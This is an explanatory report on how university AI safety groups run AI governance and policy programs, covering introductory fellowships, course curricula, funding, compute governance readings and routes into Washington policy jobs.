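# AI governance and policy tracks in university AI safety groups

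## What university AI safety groups are and how policy programs entered them

A policy track is the part of a student AI safety group's program that deals with AI governance and policy careers. At Harvard, for example, students in AISST's *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship* meet in small groups over dinner once a week for eight weeks, and discuss such questions as how regulators could audit the most advanced AI systems for dangerous capabilities. (AISST is the AI Safety Student Team. In 2022 and 2023 it went by the name Harvard AI Safety Team, or HAIST.)

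University AI safety groups are student-run organizations that teach about risks from advanced AI and help their members find work reducing them. The risks include deliberate misuse and misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its makers did not intend. Newcomers usually start with an introductory fellowship, a free and often selective discussion course in which a facilitator leads a handful of students through readings over several weeks. It is unpaid, unlike placement fellowships, which are full-time jobs lasting some months or longer at a research body, think tank or government office. Students who finish the introductory course can go on to members' meetings, talks by researchers, weekend retreats and sometimes mentored research projects. Bringing people into a field and training them in this way is called field-building.

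### Technical safety, governance and the ground between them

Technical AI safety is research on making AI systems behave as intended and testing whether they do. In March 2023, The Harvard Crimson, the university's student newspaper, described a HAIST project that involved locating the components inside an AI system responsible for a specific behavior.

AI governance means the laws, standards, institutions and company rules that shape how people build and use AI, and the research behind them. Someone working in the field might ask whether a government should require developers to register their AI models or only to disclose certain facts about them. They might also ask whether the government should enforce that requirement through rules set in advance or through rulings after something goes wrong.

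Some of these questions have no good answer until someone solves an engineering problem. For example, a rule about where advanced AI chips may go is hard to enforce if inspectors can't establish where the chips are. Developing a reliable way to verify a chip's location is part of technical AI governance, which is technical work that serves policy. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) distinguishes this field from technical AI safety by its purpose. Safety researchers try to make the system itself safer, while technical governance researchers help officials see where they need to step in, compare the measures open to them, or enforce the one they choose. The paper acknowledges that the areas overlap. A better test for dangerous capabilities, for instance, is useful both to a developer who wants to fix a model and to an auditor who wants to check it.

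Because of this overlap, computer science students in a safety group can contribute to policy work without retraining as lawyers. Reuel and colleagues sort their open problems by the reader's background: machine learning, cybersecurity, cryptography, hardware and software engineering, or mathematics. They also warn against expecting too much from technical fixes. For instance, how to include the countries that AI affects in international decisions about it is mostly not an engineering question.

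### The starting point in 2022

HAIST began in spring 2022 as a deliberately technical group. Its founder, Xander Davies, was an undergraduate who had encountered the arguments about AI risk while doing machine learning research. Its stated aim was to encourage Harvard undergraduates to pursue careers in technical AI safety. The semester before, there had been broader campus outreach on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe), with free books, reading groups and weekly dinners. HAIST's organizers thought this outreach had supplied many of their first members, but they kept the group's website and meetings focused on research, with little general talk of catastrophe. On Monday evenings members ate together, spent about half of a two-hour meeting silently reading a paper, and then discussed it. By the summer the group had more than 15 active members and plans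 for an introductory course, training in machine learning engineering, and small research projects, but no plans for policy work.

Other campuses looked similar. In 2022, one organizer knew of 16 university groups with significant AI safety activities, and raised the figure to about 30 that November. Many of the 16 were effective altruism clubs, student chapters of a movement about how to do the most good, that had taken up AI as a cause. Only "a handful" offered any governance program. This was one person's list and may have missed groups, but the usual advice to new organizers also favored technical work. It was to take a ready-made curriculum and advertise it to computer science students, if possible through the department's mailing list.

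The ready-made curriculum was AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF), named for artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Effective altruism organizers in Cambridge, England, first ran it in early 2021, and at least nine university groups, including those at Harvard, MIT, Stanford and Oxford, ran it in the first half of 2022. The course was overwhelmingly technical, even though Richard Ngo, who chose the readings, was a governance researcher at OpenAI. In the edition that Ngo (2021) presented in *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application*, students started with what AGI might be and how it could acquire bad goals, then spent weeks on training methods and on research into the inner workings of neural networks. Governance got about two hours of material in the last week with readings, so students who dropped out halfway never reached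 it.

A separate governance curriculum grew out of requests from participants. During the summer 2021 round, which had 168 participants online, the Cambridge organizers found some demand for governance and compiled a short set of readings to replace the final three weeks for interested groups. That November they released a full curriculum. The announcement, *AI Governance Course*, described an 11-week online program of readings, group discussions and speakers that took roughly two to four hours a week and ended with a four-week project. It said that no existing introduction to the field combined breadth and depth with accountability and information about careers.

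By the start of 2022, any student group that wanted a policy track could copy an existing one, but most did not. Groups that had recruited through computer science departments probably had few members who wanted such a course, and fewer who could lead one. Later that year, the Cambridge team left its parent organization to form a nonprofit, BlueDot Impact, which took over the courses. BlueDot Impact promised in *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals* that the governance course would reopen for applications in early 2023.

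### One semester at Harvard and MIT

The best early figures for comparing technical and governance programs come from autumn 2022. In three months, HAIST and a new sister group, MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), grew from about 15 students reading papers together into two large organizations. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, which their organizers wrote late in the semester, reports that over 230 people applied to the technical introductory fellowship, which they had adapted from AGISF. About 130 enrolled in 13 weekly discussion groups, and about 60 were still attending at the time of writing. The two groups also ran two governance fellowships, and 14 of the 15 people who started them were still attending.

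That is a retention rate of about 46% for the technical course and 93% for governance. The governance sample, fifteen people in two discussion groups, is too small to show that governance holds students' attention better. Each further departure would have lowered the governance rate by about seven points, and if one of the two groups had disbanded, the rate would have dropped to around 50%.

The participants probably differed too. The organizers had advertised through advanced mathematics and computer science classes, so a student in a governance group had quite likely sought one out. Many of the 130 had presumably responded to an appealing message about a technical puzzle and were still finding out whether they cared about the subject. This is a guess, since the organizers didn't say how the governance participants had found them.

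Some of the technical course's attrition also had little to do with its subject. Attrition was much higher at MIT, where the program started late and had no office, and where fewer students joined with friends. The organizers also thought they had scheduled the most popular material, recent work on the inner workings of neural networks, too late, in weeks seven and eight, after many people had left. In the online round of summer 2021, by contrast, about 71% of AGISF participants attended at least three quarters of the discussions. The measure and setting were different, but the figure suggests that a mainly technical curriculum need not lose half its students.

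The autumn figures show that policy was a small part of the program. About one in ten people who started an introductory course that semester started one on governance. More than a dozen organizers each worked over ten hours a week and gave most of their attention to the technical introductory course. Governance also had a minor place in the research scheme, which paired 20 students with mentors, some of them governance researchers.

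The outreach explains much of the proportions. The organizers pitched their programs mainly as a way to explore interesting technical problems that are also extremely important, and only secondarily as a way to do good. They asked well-connected students to message friends from problem-set groups directly, judged that this worked well, and recommended that others do the same. They reported that the people who kept coming included undergraduates, graduate students and postdocs in mathematics and computer science. This method is good for finding future machine learning researchers but not students of law or political science, who were unlikely to be on those mailing lists.

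Groups that recruited this way then had to decide whether to seek out other students for a governance track. A founder of the group at the University of Southern California, replying to the Harvard and MIT organizers, wrote that all of its members were stronger in technical subjects than in philosophy, politics or economics, and asked whether such recruiting was worth the effort. By March 2023 HAIST had 35 Harvard and MIT students, with about 50 more in its fellowship. The Harvard Crimson still portrayed it that month mainly as a research group, though one member, the MIT graduate student Stephen Casper, spoke of keeping both governance and research from falling too far behind the technology.

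### Who pays

University AI safety groups need money for weekly discussion-group dinners, rooms, retreats and, in some cases, organizers' pay. Until 2025, a major source was the University Organizer Fellowship run by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. In July of that year, Covarrubias and Topaz (2025) announced in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* that Open Philanthropy was handing its funding of AI safety group organizers to Kairos, a field-building nonprofit founded in mid-2024. Kairos combined the grants with its own mentoring program for organizers to form Pathfinder.

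Under the terms Kairos set out at the launch, a new group gets $500 at first and then a larger budget, which its organizers draft with help from a mentor who has run a group before. Some graduate students also receive a stipend for their time. Groups without their own legal entity spend the money through a capped payment card from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a partner nonprofit. Kairos said it would fund groups at about the same level as Open Philanthropy had before the handover.

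Kairos's Pathfinder Fellowship takes students who help lead, or plan to found, a university AI safety group. The group can focus on AI policy, technical safety, AI security or AI welfare (the moral interests that AI systems might have), so organizers of a policy-only group can apply to the same program as those of a technical one. Applicants need to know enough about AI risk to explain the main concerns to a beginner. Effective altruism clubs have to apply elsewhere, which presumably gives their members a reason to set up a separate AI group.

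Pathfinder has grown quickly. In autumn 2025 it had 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries, according to Kairos. In 2026 Kairos said the program had over 100 organizers a semester, up from 15 in its early days, and announced that it had raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving to cover all its work for two years. The original funder is still paying, but through Kairos. In *Head of Groups*, a job advertisement from the same year, Kairos said its network had nearly 100 groups and that it had $9.5 million to support them over two years. If all of that money reached the groups and were divided evenly, each would get nearly $50,000 a year.

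These numbers come from a fundraising announcement, an organizational profile and a job advertisement, and they measure activity. Kairos has also identified around 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after going through one of its programs. But that total includes people from its much larger research mentoring program and does not count policy-track students separately.

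### The forms in 2026

The Virginia AI Security Initiative (VAISI) at the University of Virginia opened the autumn 2026 semester with applications for two introductory fellowships, one in AI safety and one in AI policy. AISST also offers an introductory course in each. Students may take both, and AISST generally expects applicants for membership to have completed one of them, so students from the policy and technical courses discuss research papers and policy proposals together at weekly meetings. Northwestern's student group is called AI Safety & Governance. Its *Winter 2026 AI Governance Fellowship* met on four or five Thursday evenings and covered topics from AI in warfare to copyright law.

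A group can also let students choose a track after they join. In early 2025 the Oxford group, OAISI, taught all its fellows the same fundamentals for three weeks, then either technical or governance material for another three. Students did not have to know which kind of work appealed to them when they applied, which is an advantage if most applicants have never heard of either.

Some students organize around policy alone, as the group at George Washington University does. Some professional schools also have societies that grew up outside the AI safety groups. Students at the Harvard Kennedy School, Harvard's school of public policy, run a caucus on AI and other emerging technologies that is the largest student organization there. The caucus promotes responsible and beneficial technology policy in general, so a member could spend two years in it without studying the arguments about advanced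 AI that an introductory fellowship covers in its first weeks. The Harvard Law Artificial Intelligence Association leaves that teaching to AISST. Its *Getting into AI law and policy* lists AISST's introductory fellowships among the three suggestions under "Start here", above a long list of programs that offer research posts and government placements.

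## Introductory policy fellowships and the courses behind them

An introductory policy fellowship may involve only sixteen hours of reading and conversation over dinner, but other programs called fellowships take much more time. In the *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, run by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), fellows spend two weeks in Washington and then ten weeks on policy projects with an expert mentor. At the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, participants in the *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* spend three months on a supervised research project of their choice. GovAI also runs a part-time course of weekly sessions for people who already work in US policy, but calls it a "program" rather than a fellowship. "AI policy fellow" on a student's résumé could therefore refer to either a short introductory course or months of research.

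Introductory fellowships require more of students than drop-in reading groups do. Students apply for a place, join a fixed group and commit to the whole course, whereas anyone can attend a reading group just once without applying.

### Eight weeks at Harvard

AISST runs its policy fellowship every semester. Applicants don't need previous work in technology policy, though it is welcome. Past fellows have come from Harvard's law, business and public policy schools as well as from PhD programs and the undergraduate college. Where schedules allow, organizers put people with similar backgrounds in the same group. Each group meets for two hours a week in an office in Harvard Square, with lunch or dinner, and does all its reading during the meeting.

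Reading in the room means that everyone has read the text, but it limits how much a group can cover. In the first week of its summer 2025 syllabus, AISST scheduled about 45 minutes of material: the first twelve and a half minutes of an introductory video on neural networks, the summary of an essay on AI and national security, some charts of AI progress, and parts of a forecast of how far developers can scale up their models by 2030. The second week covered risks, and the third covered safety standards and regulation. In an earlier syllabus, AISST assigned about 70 minutes of reading for the third week, most of it from one long paper on regulating the most advanced models, and told groups to stop halfway through and talk.

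The online groups in AISST's *Summer AI safety intro fellowships in Boston and online* instead met for one hour and did about an hour of reading beforehand. The total time was the same, but a busy participant could turn up unprepared.

AISST says it has had over 100 applicants in the past and accepted about half. That is a big change from autumn 2022, when 15 students started the governance fellowships at Harvard and MIT combined. But AISST uses the same sentence on its pages for spring 2025 and spring 2026, so the figures don't show whether interest grew between those years. The acceptance figure also covers offers rather than people who finished.

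Students in AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* should already know the basic concepts of machine learning, and they don't discuss governance. The policy course doesn't have the same entry requirement, so it has to teach a law student what a neural network is before covering regulation.

Its questions have changed too. For spring 2025, AISST advertised two general questions, on the pace of AI progress and the risks of misuse and misalignment, and two about particular tools: how regulators could audit advanced systems, and how new hardware mechanisms could stop irresponsible actors from building powerful models. By spring 2026, AISST had kept the general questions and replaced the other two with five broader ones. Fellows now discuss whether legal liability and private oversight could encourage developers to behave responsibly, how the United States should weigh competition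 with China against cooperation on safety, how well US export controls on chips have worked, and whether early steps such as mandatory disclosure by AI companies would keep later regulation possible. They also compare "theories of victory", which range from pausing AI development through international cooperation to American dominance.

A theory of victory is an account of how the world could get safely through the arrival of very powerful AI. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, uses the term "strategic vision" for much the same thing and focuses on three dangers: a takeover by misaligned AI, a war that grows out of competition over AI, and a small group using AI to concentrate power. It argues that the right policy goals depend heavily on which vision someone holds. For example, an audit regime might look like a sensible permanent arrangement to a student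 who expects gradual progress, and like a distraction to one who thinks development has to stop. The new questions make that disagreement explicit, but they are also harder to cover in an hour of reading.

Other groups borrow the Harvard course, sometimes in an older form. Columbia's group, CAIAC, was still using AISST's four questions from spring 2025, almost word for word, to advertise its spring 2026 *Policy Fellowship*. At the University of California, Berkeley, BASIS credited Harvard for its autumn 2025 curriculum, added an opening session, and assigned the same four readings that AISST used for week one before its summer revision. Copying saves a new organizer weeks of work, but someone still has to check whether the readings are current. AISST's summer 2025 syllabus still included an explainer on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, months after President Trump revoked it.

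### One session: computing power as a lever

Sessions on computing power, or compute, are common in these courses. Brown's group, BAIST, gave the subject one of its eight sessions in autumn 2025. MIT's *Week 7* covers both compute and liability law. After the session, fellows should be able to explain how governments can use compute to govern AI, where that approach fails, and how well US export controls have worked.

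The standard reading, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), begins with what developers need to build an AI system: data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and share, but chips are physical objects, which makes them easier to govern. Training a leading model is hard to hide because it takes thousands of specialized chips in a data center that uses a great deal of power. Suppliers can withhold chips, and officials can count them and measure how much computing they do. Very few companies carry out the key steps in the supply chain.

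Sastry and colleagues describe three ways a government could use computing power to govern AI. It could monitor AI development more closely, for instance through an international registry of chips or a duty to report large training runs. It could influence who gets to build what by directing compute toward beneficial projects. Or it could enforce limits, for example by capping how many chips can be networked together or by requiring several parties to approve a risky training run. Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which of these would be desirable.

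The discussion gets harder when fellows turn to the limits of compute governance. Monitoring compute can expose private data and commercial secrets, and controlling it can concentrate power. Better algorithms allow developers to do more with the same chips, so a compute threshold set today may soon miss models it was meant to cover. Some specialized models could be dangerous even though they need little compute. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from the controls. This protects ordinary users, but fellows who favor compute governance then have to say what other policy would cover the small, dangerous models.

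Export controls give students a real policy to debate. The MIT reading is AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), a commentary in which the controls' success depends on their aim. They did well at holding back Chinese chipmaking. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and under US pressure the Dutch government blocked a sale to China's leading chipmaker. In 2025 the US commerce secretary expected Huawei to produce just 200,000 AI chips that year, while China had reportedly imported about a million downgraded Nvidia chips legally in 2024. But the controls had done little to keep Chinese models behind American ones by July 2025, when the two countries' models had similar benchmark scores.

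To judge either result, students have to imagine what would have happened without the controls. AI Frontiers suggests that China's leading chipmaker would probably have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips. This is a reasonable guess, but it assumes that the company would have bought many more machines and that the Chinese government would have invested more. Smuggling adds to the difficulty because it makes the official rules a poor guide to how many chips China really had. A shell company working with Huawei illegally obtained more than two million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC by the end of 2024.

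The Trump administration has since loosened the export controls, a decision that Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* disputes. But according to Brookings' *Ball game's over*, Chinese companies had bought none of Nvidia's newly approved H200 chips by mid-May 2026, because Beijing objected. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, and that gaps in enforcement are only part of the reason.

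A company can use a chip without possessing it by renting time in a data center abroad, which matters for the argument about chips being physical. In November the US Commerce Department tried to close this gap with restrictions on remote access, announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or certain other countries. It also extends license requirements to shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Enforcing the remote access rule depends on visibility, because somebody has to find out who owns each customer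 and how much compute that customer uses. A group that reads only the 2024 paper and the 2025 commentary will miss this newest example of that dependence.

### BlueDot Impact's governance course

Until early 2025, BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance Course* lasted twelve weeks. Participants spent eight weeks on readings and discussions, at around five hours a week, and four weeks on a project of their own. The course was free to take and cost BlueDot Impact roughly £600 per person. A shorter version, AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Fast-Track*, covered an adapted curriculum in about 15 hours over five days.

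In 2025 BlueDot Impact decided to rebuild all its courses, starting with governance. After OpenAI announced its o3 model, which performed better than even experts had expected, BlueDot concluded that the old courses left too much out. It then interviewed more than 50 experts to help plan the new ones.

The successor, BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance*, takes about 40 hours, in six units over six days or six weeks. That is about as long as the eight taught weeks of the old course, but live discussion has fallen from 16 hours to 12, reading and exercises have grown to between 24 and 30 hours, and the separate four-week project is gone. The course is still changing. In July 2026, BlueDot Impact described it as a 25-hour course and recommended taking another course first. That August, the outline in BlueDot Impact's *Power, Windows, and Dependencies* marked three of the five "contested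 questions" as unfinished.

Like AISST, BlueDot Impact has moved toward arguments over strategy. In *Visions of Victory*, participants study nine strategic visions, arranged by whether governments or private companies are in control and how widely that control is spread. In *Face off*, they then compare a moratorium on frontier AI development with a plan under which development continues subject to verified safety conditions. For each plan, they trace how it is supposed to lead to a good outcome and look for the assumption most likely to fail. Participants who reject both plans must name a premise the plans share and explain what follows from rejecting it. The compute paper by Sastry and colleagues is now optional reading for this exercise.

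In the last unit, participants work through BlueDot Impact's *Finding Your Leverage Point*. They write down what they now believe, what would change their minds and what they could contribute, then commit to one action in the next 30 days and a six-month plan. Their discussion group tries to find the strongest argument against the plan.

BlueDot Impact allowed student societies to run their own versions of the *AI Governance Course* with its public curriculum and session plans, provided they followed its guidance. AIS Collab, another course provider, built an introductory course on the same policy curriculum, according to a comment under a post by Kambar. A group too small to run its own course can send members to the free online one, and they may be able to lead discussions the following semester, though taking a course once doesn't make a student an experienced teacher. The course can also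 prepare people for more specialized study, and the organizers of the *Canadian AI Policy Course* treat it as sufficient background for applicants.

There is little evidence about what graduates of BlueDot Impact's governance course go on to do. In 2025 BlueDot Impact said that around 1,000 of the roughly 5,000 people it had trained were working in high-impact jobs, and in spring 2026 it advertised that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months". Both figures combine governance with other subjects, and neither comes with an explanation of how it was calculated. The governance course has also deliberately recruited policymakers and policy researchers, so some of its graduates probably had relevant jobs before they applied. BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* acknowledged that measuring graduates' impact directly is very hard.

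### Separate, shared or drop-in

Groups that run their own programs have to decide how much policy to teach and to whom. The choice often depends mainly on who is available to lead a discussion.

| Group | Format | Place of policy | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISST, spring 2026 | Eight weeks, two hours a week | Separate course | Experienced students |
| MIT AI Alignment, spring 2026 | Eight weeks | Part of a mostly technical course | Experienced teaching assistants |
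| OAISI, early 2025 | Six weeks, two hours a week | Optional second half | Facilitators paid by the hour |
| Northwestern, winter 2026 | Thursday evenings, 60 to 90 minutes | Separate course | Three facilitators |
| UBC, 2024–25 | Weekly, drop-in | Separate reading group | Organizers who chose the readings |

Everyone in MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* studies a little policy, including people who came for the technical material. OAISI gave fellows who chose governance about six hours of policy in the second half of its program. Fellows had to be accepted into that half, so organizers could see who was engaged before forming the specialist groups. The AI Safety & Governance student group at Northwestern offered a separate course with individual meetings and group discussions, and told applicants that it had too few experienced facilitators to admit more people.

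The same shortage prevented the AI safety group at the University of British Columbia (UBC) from running a governance course. In its first year, the group instead held a weekly drop-in policy reading group, which Lucy and Josh describe in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*. Topics included California's vetoed AI safety bill, the EU's AI Act and Canada's proposed AI law. About five people came to each session. Facilitators chose new readings every week and spent two to four hours preparing, or about 24 to 48 minutes per attendee. Some of that preparation also benefited the facilitators, since they often picked subjects they wanted to learn about.

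Lucy and Josh recommend a higher-commitment program if a group can manage one. Their technical course, which had applications, fixed groups and free dinners, drew 58 applicants in its first term and retained participants well. It differed from the drop-in program in both subject and format, so format alone may not explain the results. Still, the drop-in format had no obvious benefit for them. A ready-made syllabus would have cut the preparation, and fixed groups would have let each discussion build on the last.

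They also tried to measure whether the technical course changed participants' career plans. At the first and last sessions, participants rated from one to five how strongly they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The mean rose from 3.41 (22 responses) to 3.69 (16 responses), while the median stayed at 3.5. Josh concluded that the course may have had a modest effect but probably not a big one, which matched his impression as a facilitator.

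The rise in the mean answer from 3.41 to 3.69 doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can match a person's first answer with their last, and 22 people answered at the start but only 16 at the end. If six people with an average of about 2.7 had dropped out and the other 16 had given the same answers both times, the mean would have risen by the same amount. Chance could also explain the rise. If individual answers had a standard deviation of about one point, which is a guess, two separate samples of this size would differ by at least this much about four times in ten with no real change. The same calculation is also consistent with a true rise of nearly a full point, so the survey doesn't rule out a substantial effect. Lucy and Josh surveyed only the technical course, and only in the first semester, so the results don't show how the policy group affected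 the handful of people who attended it.

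## Preparing students for policy work in Washington

A student can finish eight weeks of discussion and understand the gaps in US export controls on chips, but still be unable to apply for a job in Congress. For example, TechCongress is a nonprofit that places people with technical skills in congressional offices as advisers. According to its *Application & Fellowship Resources*, applicants have to be US citizens or eligible for DACA, a program for immigrants who came to the country as children. They have to move to Washington, because fellows assist members of Congress at hearings and floor votes. They also need either a recent graduate degree or at least two years of full-time work after college, not counting internships. They don't need a security clearance (official permission to see classified information), but some committees that require one may hesitate to take a fellow who lacks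 it.

Applicants also have to write a technology policy memo, a short document in which the writer typically advises an official on what to do about a problem and why. Discussion groups give students practice in talking about policy, which is a different skill. Contacts shouldn't help in the first round, because TechCongress reviews those applications without names. They matter more later, when fellows have three weeks to find an office that wants them. TechCongress introduces fellows to staff, but the search is mainly up to the fellow, so someone who already knows a few congressional staffers has a head start.

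A student group can offer writing practice and introductions. It can also tell members early about the entry rules, including the citizenship and experience requirements it can't help them meet. A second-year student who hopes to work in Congress can then plan to get a master's degree or a technical job first.

### A weekend workshop in 2023

In an early attempt to supply the contacts, the Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment announced a three-day workshop in Arlington, Virginia, just outside Washington, for February 17–20, 2023. They offered to pay for travel, housing and food. They planned reading sessions, problem-solving exercises, and question sessions and social events with people who worked on AI governance and policy.

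They wanted to reach students from any university and early-career professionals who already knew the arguments about catastrophic risk and were considering governance careers. They also wanted to reach Harvard and MIT students who were interested in AI policy but had not engaged much with those arguments. This second group would first attend three two-hour discussion sessions, less than half the length of AISST's current policy course.

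The program also included a simulation in which participants played public and private actors responding to an AI-related crisis. Such an exercise can teach students to act within the limited powers of one role while guessing what others will do, which readings rarely teach.

The organizers were especially interested in applicants with technical backgrounds who wanted to explore governance. This fits the membership of both groups at the time, and it means the organizers treated policy as a second option for people who could already do technical work. The announcement describes only plans, so it doesn't show how the weekend went or what participants did afterwards.

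### Georgia Tech's replies to the government

Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative also started from a technical base. It received over 160 applications for its technical introductory fellowship in the 2024–25 academic year. In February 2025, its members joined the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, at an exhibition in Washington, where they showed congressional staff that a commercial chatbot's safeguards could fail. Yixiong and Parv, in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, write that publicizing the demonstration improved the group's credibility on campus and renewed interest in its governance work. They don't report any effect on the staff who watched it.

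The group then answered two requests for information (RFIs), in which government agencies ask the public for written comments on a policy question. One was about the national AI Action Plan and the other about a strategic plan for AI research and development. About 12 members wrote the replies over roughly three weeks. It was the first time the group had directly involved public policy students and faculty, and the effort grew into a governance working group.

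Responding to an agency's request for information (RFI) suits students well. There is a deadline, the agency reads the responses, and students need neither a credential nor a trip to Washington. Each participant helps write a finished policy document. But an agency may receive thousands of comments, so a submission is better evidence that students have practiced policy writing than that they have influenced policy.

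Faculty were harder to attract. One of the few things that worked was a tabletop exercise about the arrival of AGI. According to Yixiong and Parv, senior professors came even though they found the game's conditions ridiculous.

In April 2026 Georgia Tech reported that more than 70 students took part in the group's fellowship each semester, and that its alumni had gone to organizations including RAND, a large policy research institute, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which runs a placement fellowship. The university did not say how many alumni had done so. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* also lists Rocio Perales Valdes, the group's co-director, who leads its policy work. Perales Valdes had also studied deepfake legislation with a professor and chaired a university subcommittee on AI, so it's hard to say how much the student group contributed to this appointment.

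### A semester at George Washington University

The AI Policy Accelerator (AIPA) at George Washington University is the policy-only group documented in the most detail, although nearly all the evidence comes from its founder. The founder, who had taken BlueDot Impact's governance course, started AIPA in January 2026, in their final semester. The campus is three blocks from the White House and has many students of politics and international affairs, but until then it had no student group devoted to AI policy.

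AIPA operates inside the university's chapter of the Alexander Hamilton Society, a national organization that prepares students for foreign-policy and national security careers. The chapter provided official club status, publicity, an existing network of students and part of the funding. Most of the remaining funding came through Pathfinder. The semester's total cost was in the low thousands of dollars.

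AIPA is nonpartisan. If it invites a Democratic speaker, it aims to invite a Republican soon afterwards. Members don't have to believe that AI threatens human survival, or even that AGI is possible. Representatives of Horizon and TechCongress gave career advice. A researcher from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, spoke about who should govern AI and then took a small group to dinner.

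The group also visited the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that hosts the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A friend of a friend of the founder worked there and helped arrange a three-hour tour. Students spent 45 minutes of it talking with one of the main people who wrote NIST's framework for managing AI risks.

About 50 students attended at least one event, and about a dozen came regularly. The most demanding program was a writing fellowship with eight weekly 90-minute workshops, in which students researched and drafted a policy memo. Twelve students signed up and five finished. Attendance was irregular, many participants arrived without having done the work, and several rushed their memos at the end. The founder doubts the fellowship was worth the time.

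In an exit survey, participants gave an average of 8.3 out of 10 for how much they had learned about AI policy and 7.1 for how much AIPA had helped their careers. Three members reported getting a role in technology policy or at a think tank, and three more were waiting to hear back. The founder acknowledges that people who disliked the group had probably left before the survey, and that some of the successful members would have done well anyway, but is still fairly confident that at least three members are now heading for careers in AI safety or policy because of the group.

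The founder spent about 15 hours a week on AIPA, and about five other organizers spent roughly 5 hours each, or about 40 hours a week in total. Over a 14-week semester, that is about 560 hours, or about 190 hours per claimed career change.

This figure is only illustrative. The founder's estimate of three is a judgment about what people would have done without the group, and nobody can check it. If the true number were one, the organizers would have spent 560 hours per person, and if it were six, about 93. A student heading for a policy career in May could also be doing something else by the following year. The calculation leaves out the time of participants, speakers and the founder's mentor, and it divides all the organizers' hours among three people although dozens of others attended. A second semester might also take fewer hours, because recruiting and setting up took the whole first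 month.

Most of the memos covered topics the founder considers minor, such as deepfakes and mental health chatbots, and many members never grasped the arguments about superintelligence and human extinction. The founder regrets both outcomes, which resulted partly from the open membership rule and from letting participants choose their subjects.

Such memos may still have been reasonable job preparation. TechCongress' *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship* lists issues including facial recognition, election security and health technology, which are closer to deepfakes than to superintelligence. The regret makes more sense if the group aims to get people working on catastrophic risks than if it aims to get them into any policy job.

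Weak technical knowledge is a problem for either purpose. The founder thought that by the end of the semester, most members could not have accurately explained what a GPU is (the type of chip used to train AI models) or how training a model differs from running it. TechCongress looks for people who can explain technology to those who don't know it. The founder felt out of their depth teaching the material alone and suggests more joint events with computer scientists.

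The founder would replace the writing fellowship with a reading group and help individuals who want to write memos. This would save organizers time, but members would lose regular practice at the kind of writing TechCongress requires in its application. The UBC organizers came to the opposite view after running their own reading group.

AIPA also argues for policy careers on the grounds that a few people in the right place can matter a great deal. Its founder's example is a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws, which supposedly "narrowly failed" in the Senate in 2025 after about a dozen AI safety activists opposed it. However, senators voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium from a budget bill, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

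The result may still have been uncertain shortly before the vote. Axios (2025) reported that Senator Marsha Blackburn had just abandoned an agreement with the moratorium's sponsor, Ted Cruz, on a weaker version. Activists might have helped at that stage. But 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and organizations on both left and right had also opposed the measure, so the episode is poor evidence that a dozen people decided the result.

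### The student conference of April 2026

Thirty-five students from universities across the East Coast met in Washington from April 9 to 12, 2026, for a conference on AI policy careers. Eight students, including AIPA's founder, organized it. They started planning after meeting other organizers at a Pathfinder retreat in January, which left them less than three months to prepare. The program included workshops, informal meals, and talks by people from RAND and several Washington think tanks. Five students came from George Washington University.

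A shared conference makes sense for groups outside the capital, since 35 students can meet the same speakers on one trip. The founder reported a few weeks later that most participants and guests found it productive, though this is an organizer's impression. It is too early to know whether the contacts led to jobs.

### Placement fellowships

Placement fellowships are the usual next step for students who want policy experience. The table gives the 2027 terms of three programs, taken from GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, TechCongress's announcements, and Horizon's call for applications as it appears in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

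| Program | Length | Pay | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, winter | Three months | $21,000 in total | People with the right to work in the US, including undergraduates |
| Horizon, junior fellow | Six months | $78,000 base salary | Typically under three years of full-time work and no PhD |
| Horizon, fellow | 12 months, with a possible second term | $130,000 base salary | Typically at least three years of relevant work, or a PhD |
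| TechCongress, early-career | January to October | $6,500 a month | US citizens and DACA-eligible people with two to six years' experience, including graduate study |

Neither Horizon nor TechCongress offers new bachelor's graduates without work experience a direct route into a congressional office. Horizon places its junior fellows only at think tanks, and TechCongress excludes people who have just finished a bachelor's degree and have no work experience. A graduate degree can open the TechCongress route. In 2024, AISST reported that a member who had just completed a Harvard PhD in computer science was about to become a TechCongress fellow.

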